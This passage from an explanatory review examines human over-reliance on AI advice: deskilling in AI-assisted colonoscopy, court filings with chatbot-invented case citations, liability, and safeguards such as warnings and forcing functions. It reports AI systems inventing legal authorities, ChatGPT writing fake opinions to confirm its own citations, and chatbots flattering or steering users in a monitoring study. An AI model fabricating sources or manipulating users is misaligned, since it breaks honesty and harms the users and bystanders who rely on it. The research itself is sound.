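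In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but dispute the word "deskilling". They suggest that doctors move their effort to tasks the software doesn't do, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This "skill reallocation" would do harm mainly when the AI was absent or wrong. The Polish records don't include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't show whether this happened. In reply to these and other critics, Budzyń's team describes its study as a source of hypotheses and calls for proper trials.

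### Later studies of the same software habit

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports in how many examinations the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

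| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination, probably because some doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last stage. The software helped these doctors while it was on, but there was no clear sign that it had improved or reduced their own skill.

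The Norwegian result doesn't flatly contradict the Polish one, because its plausible range for the experienced doctors still includes a fall from about 28% to 23%. It excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and any loss in Poland may have been mainly in small growths, because doctors there found about as many advanced adenomas as before. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor who expects the software to mark growths may search less carefully on a day when it is off, then search carefully again once it is gone for good.

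The trial has the same basic weakness as the Polish study, since every doctor used AI and there was no comparison group. The less experienced doctors' last-stage examinations took place an average of about 17 months after their first-stage ones. These doctors would probably have improved in that time anyway, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from AI use.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study that included more doctors. The 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, while those with low rates showed no significant change. Neither group seems to have lost skill, but the better doctors may have been improving for reasons unrelated to AI.

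Doctors in that study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software may have drawn their attention to small, mostly harmless growths. The study didn't assign patients at random, so those examined without AI may also have been sicker. If the letter is right, a doctor's overall detection rate could hold steady while she became worse at finding the growths that matter most.

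### When AI use builds skill

Some learners do as well or better on their own after using AI. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners learned programming with or without Codex, an early AI code generator. Those with Codex got 1.8 times as much of their code right during training. On later tests without it, they did as well as the others, and slightly better after a week, though that difference could be due to chance.

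This seems to conflict with Shen and Tamkin's result, but after each task in which the AI could write the code, the beginners also had to modify code by hand. That may have given them the practice that the programmers who delegated everything to GPT-4o missed. Beginners who already had more programming skill tended to gain more, so this kind of training could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

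The design of the AI may also matter. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students through the work did less harm. This is evidence that better design can reduce the harm, but not that it can leave students better off than ordinary practice.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could explain the difference. Randomized trials haven't settled whether training with AI has this effect. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced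 Endoscopists* pools five trials with 3,158 patients and finds that trainees detect more adenomas while using AI, but leaves the effect on their later work without AI as the main question for future research.

Experts can learn from AI as well. Vicente and colleagues describe research by Shin and others on the board game Go, which found that players' own moves became more accurate and more creative after the arrival of AlphaGo, an exceptionally strong AI player. A Go player who copies a bad move may find out when she loses, but Vicente's medical students had no such feedback. They also learned a little from the AI's correct advice. After the AI was removed, they made almost no errors on the other clear-cut samples, compared with 2% in the control group. They seem to have learned from both its correct and its incorrect advice.

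### From unaided skill to catching errors

These studies mostly measured how well people perform without AI. We can only infer that people who do worse alone will also catch fewer of an AI's errors, but the inference is plausible, because someone who no longer knows the right answer can't defend it when the AI gives a wrong one. In the invented example of novices and experts, the experts kept 48 of their 80 right answers when the AI was wrong. If years of AI use lowered the 80 to 70 and the experts still gave up 40% of their right answers, they would keep 42.

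AI use may also change how well people resist the AI's errors. People with the same unaided accuracy can differ greatly in this, as the residents and specialists in the Munich aneurysm experiment did. An expert who gets slightly worse at finding adenomas might still be good at dismissing false marks, because she has seen so many. Another might keep her unaided skill but stop checking the software, much as pilots do with reliable automation.

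A direct test would assign some professionals to months of work with AI and others to the same work without it, then give both groups AI output with planted errors. None of these studies included such a test. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come fairly close, since much of checking AI-written code is finding faults in it. The inference from these studies to catching AI errors is strongest for Vicente's students. A student who has adopted the AI's false rule will reach the same wrong answer on her own, so she will have no reason to object to the AI's advice even if she forms her own view before looking at it.

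## Invented court citations and who bears the harm

Researchers running an experiment know which of the AI's answers are wrong, but in ordinary work an error usually comes to light only if somebody checks. Court filings are one of the few places where outsiders can see errors being caught, because a cited case either exists or doesn't, and judges often explain publicly what they found. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI "hallucinations", which are mostly citations of cases that don't exist.

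By late November 2026 he had found 2,334 of these decisions worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%).

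### A law firm and a father

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first of these cases to become famous, an airline asked a New York court to dismiss a passenger's injury claim. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. They had used ChatGPT to check its own answer, and it had written the opinions too.

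In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He attached one of the fake cases to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both of the main American legal research services then copied that case into their collections and turned the citations inside it into links, which led to other fake cases. They removed the text within a few days.

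The self-represented litigant was a father in a British family court case from July 2025. His written submissions relied on many authorities, particularly about autism. The judge noticed that they weren't genuine and concluded that an AI had apparently produced them. Charlotin lists the father's use of AI only as "implied", so it isn't clear what he asked or whether he tried to check the answers. The court ordered him to pay £5,900 in costs, partly because of the fake cases.

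The father bore the consequences of his own mistake, whereas the passenger in the Avianca case had left the research to his lawyers. The ruling entitled the passenger only to a letter.

Catching an invented case takes little legal knowledge, since anyone can search for its name. Lawyers who cite one have usually skipped an easy check. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that many of the lawyers, despite their legal expertise, hadn't understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. Legal expertise matters more when the AI cites a real case but misdescribes the decision, because a reader has to understand the decision to notice the error.

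Time and support probably matter as well. Half of the 129 firms in Pfefferkorn's analysis were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. She suggests that these lawyers have heavy caseloads and few people to help them. But she doesn't compare these figures with small firms' share of all court filings, and large firms may catch more of their errors before filing.

Some lawyers who cite invented cases may not have set out to use AI. In 2026 a senior British prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*).

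### Why the split is not a rate

The American figures can't establish whether people without legal training are more likely to trust an invented citation, although they seem to suggest it. Testing this would require dividing each group's count by the number of AI-assisted filings it made, and nobody knows those numbers. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Invented numbers of AI-assisted filings | Self-represented (885 entries) | Lawyers (587 entries) |
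|---|---|---|
| 20,000 self-represented, 5,000 by lawyers | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| 5,000 self-represented, 20,000 by lawyers | 17.7% | 2.9% |

Under the first set of numbers, lawyers' filings contain errors almost three times as often as self-represented people's filings, but under the second, self-represented people's filings contain them six times as often as lawyers'.

It is difficult to estimate how many filings involve AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California. The researchers also found that one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings. For their estimate, they calibrated detectors on filings from Charlotin's database. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for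 People Without Lawyers* reports that AI drafting has grown most among people without lawyers.

A rough comparison per court case is possible instead. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that 17% of federal civil cases filed since the release of ChatGPT had a self-represented plaintiff, up from 11% before. If the same share held across all American courts, self-represented people would have about seven times as many entries per case as lawyers. They may have more entries because they use AI more often, so the gap doesn't show that they are easier to mislead each time they use it. The comparison also ignores self-represented defendants and applies a federal share to a database that includes state courts.

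Courts may also catch the two groups' errors at different rates. A person without a lawyer often faces an opponent who has one, and that lawyer has a strong reason to check the citations. A judge might also read a layperson's brief more sceptically. But a judge might ignore a layperson's fake case without comment and write a formal ruling about a lawyer's, because lawyers have professional duties. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

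Some fake citations succeed, at least for a while. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia judge who sided with a party that had apparently relied on invented cases. An appeals court later vacated the order, but the error might never have become public if the losing side had not appealed.

Even the known cases are hard to count. UNC Law Library reports that in early June 2026 Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases, while the research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797, respectively. Coverage outside the United States is thinner because court records are often harder to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British list, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

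These gaps also make the trend hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Robert reports that he largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, which is plausible. But he may still find more decisions from recent months. The remaining errors could also be harder to spot, because a quick search for a real case's name won't show that the case was misdescribed.

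### Reported incidents in other fields

The same problem affects counts that cover more than the courts. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from 2015 to 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They had three language models decide whether each incident involved over-reliance, and counted it only if all three agreed. One researcher then checked the models' ratings.

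The number of over-reliance incidents rose over the decade, and their share of all incidents did not fall. This doesn't show that people became more trusting, because far more people were using AI by 2025, and the number would have risen even if each person had been as careful as before. Journalists also became more interested in AI failures, and they are more likely to write about a lawyer who cited six fake cases than about someone who followed bad advice on a tax return.

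The definition also covers any case in which people relied on an AI system, chatbot or not, without adequate checking or supervision, not only cases in which they accepted a wrong answer. Requiring all three models to agree probably excludes some borderline cases.

### From errors to harm

The amount of harm that over-reliance causes depends on five things:

harm = number of uses × AI error rate × share of errors followed × share of those that nobody later catches × loss per error

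Most of the experiments on pilots, doctors and teachers were about the third term. Charlotin's database is about the fourth, but it includes only the errors that somebody caught.

Suppose 100 tenants each ask a chatbot about their own housing disputes ten times a year, and 100 professional housing advisers each ask it about their clients' disputes 200 times a year. All the figures in the table are invented.

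| | Tenants | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| AI error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of errors followed | 60% | 20% |
| Share of those nobody later catches | 80% | 50% |
| Harmful errors per year | 48 | 200 |
| Loss per error | $500 | $500 |
| Total loss | $24,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss per use | $24 | $5 |

Advisers follow the chatbot's errors a third as often as tenants do when they see them, and their colleagues catch half of the errors they follow. A tenant is therefore much safer asking an adviser than asking the chatbot. But the advisers' mistakes do four times as much damage in total, because advisers handle twenty times as many questions. Halving the share of errors followed would save $50,000 a year among the advisers, compared with $12,000 among the tenants. If training worked equally well on both groups, someone who could afford to train only one would do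 more good by training the advisers.

The share of an AI's errors that get past both an expert and a later reviewer is the share the expert follows times the share of those that the reviewer misses. Suppose half of an AI's errors are obvious and half are subtle. Experts follow none of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, or 20% overall. A reviewer shown the same mixture would miss none of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, or 40% overall. Multiplying 20% by 40% suggests that 8% of the AI's errors get through. The true figure is 16%, because only subtle errors reach the reviewer, and she misses 80% of those. A hospital that tested its doctors and its reviewers separately, on the same mixture of errors, could make this mistake and underestimate the harm by half.

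The formula also leaves out the harm from errors that somebody catches, which is most of what courts complain about. It leaves out benefits too. The tenants may still be better off with the chatbot than with no help, just as the students in Skitka's experiment were better off with an aid that misled them on some events.

The loss from each error also varies widely. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win after citing invented cases, because they were right on the merits. Their clients may lose almost nothing.

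### Harm to the users themselves

AI advice can harm users even when none of it is clearly wrong. In a randomized experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave some owners a GPT-4-based business mentor on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. Access to the AI had no clear effect on average, but businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those that had been struggling did about 8% to 10% worse.

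The losses fell on the owners who could least afford them, but the experiment doesn't establish that novices followed wrong advice while experts rejected it. Business advice has no answer key, so the researchers couldn't plant errors or count how many people followed them. An early version of the paper suggested that the struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. Another possible explanation is that sound general advice, such as spending more on advertising, helps a healthy business but hurts one that is short of cash.

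The evidence on self-represented litigants is weaker because nobody assigned them AI at random. Cohen-Sasson looked at free-form complaints in two large categories of federal cases and flagged those with features of AI writing. After subtracting the share the same method would have flagged before ChatGPT, he estimated that 13.9% of the recent complaints were AI-like. The flagged complaints cited more law than the rest but were no more likely to win. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

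AI may have made those complaints worse, or it may have helped people file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped. In the second case, they lost time and perhaps a filing fee, but AI didn't spoil a good case. The flagged complaints also came more often from people who hadn't appeared in the data before.

### Harm to people who never chose the tool

When a housing adviser passes on a chatbot's bad advice, the client, unlike a tenant who asks the chatbot directly, did not choose to consult it and may not know that AI was involved. The same is true of patients when a radiologist accepts an AI's false flag, and of pupils when a teacher leaves an AI's harsh grade uncorrected.

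Lawyers sometimes file invented citations without knowing it. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a 2025 Utah case, an unlicensed law clerk asked ChatGPT for help with a petition, and the firm's lawyers filed it without reviewing it. According to Charlotin, the other side showed that one of the cited cases existed only in ChatGPT's output. The penalty was $1,000.

Punishing a lawyer for citing invented cases can harm the client further. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after the lawyer cited fictitious cases in three filings. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, but the plaintiffs had to carry on without the lawyer they had chosen. Pfefferkorn points out that some clients are facing prison or the loss of their parental rights.

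Opponents bear costs in both kinds of case, because somebody has to search for decisions that don't exist. They may recover little of that money from a person who couldn't afford a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found that courts had fined at least 24 self-represented Americans in the database, one of them more than $66,000. Charlotin cautions that the fake citations are often only one of several reasons for such penalties, because many of these people also bring abusive lawsuits.

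Whether the harm falls on the user or a bystander therefore doesn't depend only on the user's expertise. But experts act for other people more often, so more of the harm from their over-reliance falls on people who had no chance to check the answer.

### Who should pay

American courts usually hold the lawyer who signed a filing responsible for its errors, whatever tool the lawyer used. In a 2026 case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer had used a product from Westlaw, an established legal publisher, and the appeals court said that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted providers. A 2025 study by Magesh and others, which UNC Law Library cites, supports the court's warning. It found that AI tools built for legal research hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

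The main argument for this rule is that the lawyer is the last person who can easily stop the error. Looking up a case takes minutes, and clients pay lawyers to take that care. The penalties are mostly modest, though. Among the American lawyer entries with a dollar figure, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, including awards of the other side's fees. Courts also punish lawyers for covering up. In one case with a $2,500 penalty, the judges wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

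The argument is weaker where checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. She follows her department's guideline and consults an AI system, which she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system estimates a 76% chance that a patient with chest pain has condition A, so she starts the treatment for A. The patient has one of eight other conditions that the system gave a combined 11% chance, and the treatment for A is dangerous for people with that condition.

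By the usual legal standard, a doctor who follows an AI system's wrong advice is negligent if a specialist would have decided correctly. Holm and colleagues think this is unfair in most such cases, because the doctor's employer told her to use the system and gave her little time to question it. They accept that a doctor who follows obviously flawed advice can still be negligent. The same reasoning would excuse few of the lawyers who cited invented cases, because they could have discovered the problem with a simple search.

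Putting all the liability on the professional can also make over-reliance worse. The Munich radiologists, for example, feared being sued for overruling the AI. A person who expects blame only for disagreeing with the system has a reason to agree with it, even where the law requires human oversight.

The patient could instead sue the hospital, either as the doctor's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care. This makes sense if the hospital chose the tool and set the workload, because it could buy a more accurate system, give doctors more time or add a second check, none of which a junior doctor can do.

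Suing the developer is similarly attractive, because a developer can reduce the error rate for every user at once. But fault is hard to prove. The error may have come from incorrect patient data or from the system itself, and Holm and colleagues note that even the system's designers often can't explain its reasoning in terms a person can follow. In the chest-pain example, if the system is right to give condition A a 76% chance, about one in four such patients still won't have it, so one bad outcome doesn't show that the estimate was faulty.

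Developers could also be liable for how they describe their products. Pfefferkorn argues that companies selling legal AI have a duty not to oversell it or hide its flaws, though she still holds lawyers responsible for what they file. An insurer has gone further and sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, according to Bloomberg Government, alleging that OpenAI's chatbot persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. The insurer never chose to use the chatbot but says it bore the cost of the advice.

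Holm and colleagues prefer no-fault compensation for medical injuries, under which patients don't have to prove that anyone was negligent. New Zealand has had such a scheme for personal injuries since 1974. An injured patient there can't sue for damages but can apply to a public body, which pays if the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given her underlying health. General taxation and levies on earners fund the payments. Such a scheme would greatly help a patient harmed by AI advice, because she wouldn't need to work out whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer made the mistake.

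The usual objections to no-fault schemes are cost and deterrence. More people qualify for payment, and New Zealand's spending on medical injuries rose after it stopped requiring proof of medical error in 2005. If nobody has to pay for a particular mistake, a hospital may also have less reason to prevent the next one. Supporters reply that doctors report errors more openly when they don't fear a lawsuit, which would help hospitals find where a tool fails. A government could keep some of the deterrent by charging developers and hospitals according to how many injuries their systems contribute to. It would then have to decide which injuries those were, a question patients can avoid under a no-fault scheme.

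## Which safeguards work, and for whom

Safeguards such as warnings and explanations are meant to stop users from following an AI's errors. They can fail because people keep accepting wrong advice, or because people start rejecting so much correct advice that they end up worse off. Few experiments measure both kinds of failure, and even fewer compare experts with novices.

### Warnings

The easiest safeguard is to tell users that the AI makes mistakes, in the hope that they will check its advice more often. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this three times in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They reused the tissue samples of the invented "Lindsay syndrome", and the AI was again wrong on 10 of 60.

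| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students, "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 29% | 13% | Not tested |
| 198 online participants, general warning | 30% | 17% | Not tested |
| 243 online participants, same general warning | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the student experiment, another group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct. These students made errors on 20% of the samples, compared with 13% for students who read the equivalent statement that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. The gap could be due to chance. Still, a company that wants careful users has some reason to advertise its product's error rate instead of its accuracy.

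A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes worked in one experiment but had no significant effect when the researchers repeated it. With or without the warning, people who had AI made at least eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone.

Most participants knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, but people can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which answers to doubt. In the last experiment, about 85% of those who had read the warning said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at 20% on average, close to the true 17%.

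After the researchers switched the AI off, participants who had read the warning made errors on 15% of the same kind of sample, compared with 24% for those who hadn't read it and 6% for those who had never had AI. This is only weak evidence that the warning gives lasting protection, because the 15% wasn't significantly below the 24%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from learning the AI's mistakes, but they base this on the 15% no longer being significantly above the 6%.

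The warnings took seconds to read and didn't noticeably increase errors on the samples that the AI got right. But people could judge those samples easily without help, so ignoring good advice was unlikely to cause mistakes. A warning could lead to more errors in a task where users need the AI.

None of those participants were experts, but a hiring experiment by Kupfer and others included both experts and novices. *Can Less Be More?* (2025), by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, reports that awareness of possible errors made both groups review the AI's advice more thoroughly and decide better, and that novices benefited most from detailed instructions. Vicente and Matute, however, cite the same experiment as not clearly showing better decisions. The safest reading is that warnings can make people check more, but that checking helps only if they can recognize the errors.

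A warning may work better beside the questionable advice than before the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate program that monitors a chatbot and alerts the user when it flatters, promotes a brand or manipulates in other ways. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation. Without the program, they went along with 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Alerts during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%, but a briefing beforehand made no significant difference.

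Manipulation isn't quite the same as error, and this result doesn't show whether the alerts also put people off good recommendations. The approach also needs a program that can spot bad advice, and if that program were very reliable, a company could use it to correct the chatbot before the user saw anything. Alerts also tend to lose their effect as people get used to them, which a short experiment can't measure.

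### Letting people see the AI fail

Someone who has seen an aid fail has a more vivid reason to check it than someone who has only read a warning. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students spent about four hours learning the system, including how to find and fix faults by hand, and had to pass a test. They then received an aid that diagnosed each fault and repaired it if they agreed. They could check a diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, and the researchers told all of them to check every one.

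For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before making a final mistake. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early mistake followed the final one (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't (20%).

Among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had seen it fail early took about as long as the others and opened more of the readings they needed to check its correct diagnoses (97% compared with 92%). But their trust in the aid fell sharply and never quite reached the other group's level. Vicente and Matute point out that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use AI, so trainers should probably show a realistic number of failures among many successes.

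The comparison rests on only 11 mistakes, each by a different student. Five of these students had opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Most of the five seem not to have taken in what they saw. Requiring users to open the evidence before accepting advice would therefore not have prevented these five mistakes.

Reichenbach and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which failures during training also made people less complacent. Neither result shows whether experts or novices benefit more. The students had all learned to do the job without the aid, which made them more like trained operators than members of the public. A novice may not notice a failure, as in the experiment where people kept believing a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row. The trainer would have to point out each error to novices and explain it.

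### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve a similar purpose.

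The best-known test is a 2021 Harvard experiment by Buçinca and others, discussed in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. The analysis covered 199 Americans recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the other two.

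| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after an answer, a click or a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points when it appeared immediately, and the extra step reduced that drop by 19 points. But the step also seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the meals that the AI got right, which were three times as common. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed. If they stayed the same size, the extra step would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 80% of the time. It could still be worthwhile where following wrong advice is especially harmful.

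In the experiment, the extra steps mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Agreement among the others fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three kinds of step didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than simply waiting. It also didn't compare experts with novices.

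Later results are less encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. In their own experiment, participants asked to write a response to each alert followed 63.0% of the steered recommendations, not significantly fewer than participants who received no alerts.

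In the small Milan mammogram experiment, having readers judge the image before seeing the AI's advice reduced the share of cases in which wrong advice misled them by only 2 or 3 percentage points. The reduction was similar for the least and the most experienced readers.

The extra steps also take time. A doctor who waited 30 seconds for advice on each of 60 cases a day would lose half an hour. Participants in the Harvard experiment found these versions of the tool more complex, and a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM expects most consumers to abandon tools that demand effort. Professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to put up with the extra effort.

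### Explanations and confidence scores

An AI's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did in the experiment with tutors, even though it is supposed to show the user where the AI's reasoning goes wrong.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 92 radiologists. Each radiologist graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists could see only the suggestion. Others could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, or a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion, such as the shape and density of a lump.

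The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Neither type of explanation, a heatmap or a chart, significantly affected their errors. They opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, which could explain why it didn't help. But they looked at the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, and it didn't help either.

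The study also tried to change the radiologists' attitudes. Before starting, some watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, some about its weaknesses, and some about both. The videos made no significant difference, and neither did experience with mammograms or with AI tools. However, each of the seven groups had about 13 radiologists, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. More than half of the radiologists also read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the study is a poor test of whether specialists can use explanations well.

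The extra information didn't significantly lengthen the readings, which took about 1.3 minutes each. Distrusting the suggestions in general would have done little to help the radiologists. When they disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time, often because the suggestion was correct.

Explanations can work as a safeguard when they make an AI's answers easy to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) argues that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, in the paper's five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

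A link to the exact sentence in a contract lets a reader quickly check a claim about that contract. A heatmap on a mammogram doesn't make a diagnosis quick to check, because deciding whether the highlighted patch is cancer takes much the same skill as reading the scan. Explanations might therefore help experts more, since experts can check them faster, but the evidence so far doesn't confirm this. In the experiment with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, the results were broadly similar for radiologists with more and less experience.

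Displaying the AI's confidence is a simpler way to tell users where to look. In the Harvard experiment, some participants who got advice immediately were also shown the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, but they did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. The experiment did not compare experts with novices. Seeing the AI's confidence does not seem to fully protect professional radiologists, since those in the large chest X-ray experiment saw its probabilities and still did worse with its help when it was uncertain.

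A confidence score takes almost no time to read, but it can direct attention away from errors as well as towards them. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain, including five of the wrong ones. A user who checks only the uncertain answers can catch at most half of the errors. The other five have high confidence scores, which make them harder to doubt.

### Giving less finished advice

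Another option is to lower the level of automation, so that the AI provides information but the user draws the conclusion. This should keep users thinking about alternatives, but the simulator experiments on ice gave mixed evidence on whether it reduces the harm from wrong advice.

de Vries and colleagues compared the effect on 11 physicians and 10 medical students, who chose treatments for children's broken forearms. One version of their system recommended a diagnosis and treatment and defended them. The other gave feedback on whatever diagnosis the user proposed and let her compare several. Some of the system's recommendations were deliberately wrong.

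The effect of switching versions did not differ significantly between physicians and students. The researchers nevertheless see a hint that students handled wrong advice worse with the less automated version. This is plausible, because a student who can't think of the right diagnosis has nothing useful to propose. But even the hint is unreliable, because the paper's text and the note under its results table contradict each other about which version a positive score favours.

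Advice that is less finished leaves more work for the user, and novices may lose much of the benefit of an AI that is usually right. This experiment had only 21 participants, too few to measure the size of either drawback.

### Testing each group before deployment

None of these safeguards is reliable enough for a hospital or company to assume it will work. An organization can instead test the AI, together with any planned safeguard, on the people who will use it.

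The test should assess each kind of user, such as trainees, general radiologists and breast specialists, separately. Each group should judge a set of cases with and without the AI, several weeks apart. A random half of each group should use the AI first, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the AI. The judgments made without the AI give the group's unaided accuracy.

The AI should be wrong about as often as it will be in real work. Mistakes the product has actually made are better seeded errors than invented ones. They should include both missed problems and false alarms, because expertise can protect people from one kind but not the other.

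A test with a realistic error rate has to be large. Estimating how often a group resists wrong advice to within about 10 percentage points takes about 100 judgments of wrong advice. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, getting those 100 takes 2,000 judgments in total, or 100 cases for each of 20 people. A test with a higher error rate would be shorter but would make people more wary.

The organization can then measure how much each group gains when the AI is right and loses when the AI is wrong, and use these two amounts to calculate the group's break-even accuracy. The figures in this example are invented.

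| With an AI that is right 90% of the time | Trainees | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is right: without it / with it | 65% / 85% | 95% / 97% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong: without it / with it | 45% / 15% | 80% / 50% |
| Break-even accuracy | 60% | 94% |
| Overall accuracy: without AI / with AI | 63% / 78% | 93.5% / 92.3% |
| Change in percentage points | +15 | −1.2 |

Both groups lose 30 points when the AI's advice is wrong, but when it is right, the trainees gain 20 points and the specialists only 2. The AI is right 90% of the time, which is far above the accuracy at which the trainees would break even and slightly below the accuracy at which the specialists would. On these figures, the hospital should give the AI to the trainees but not the specialists, unless a safeguard reduces the specialists' loss from wrong advice.

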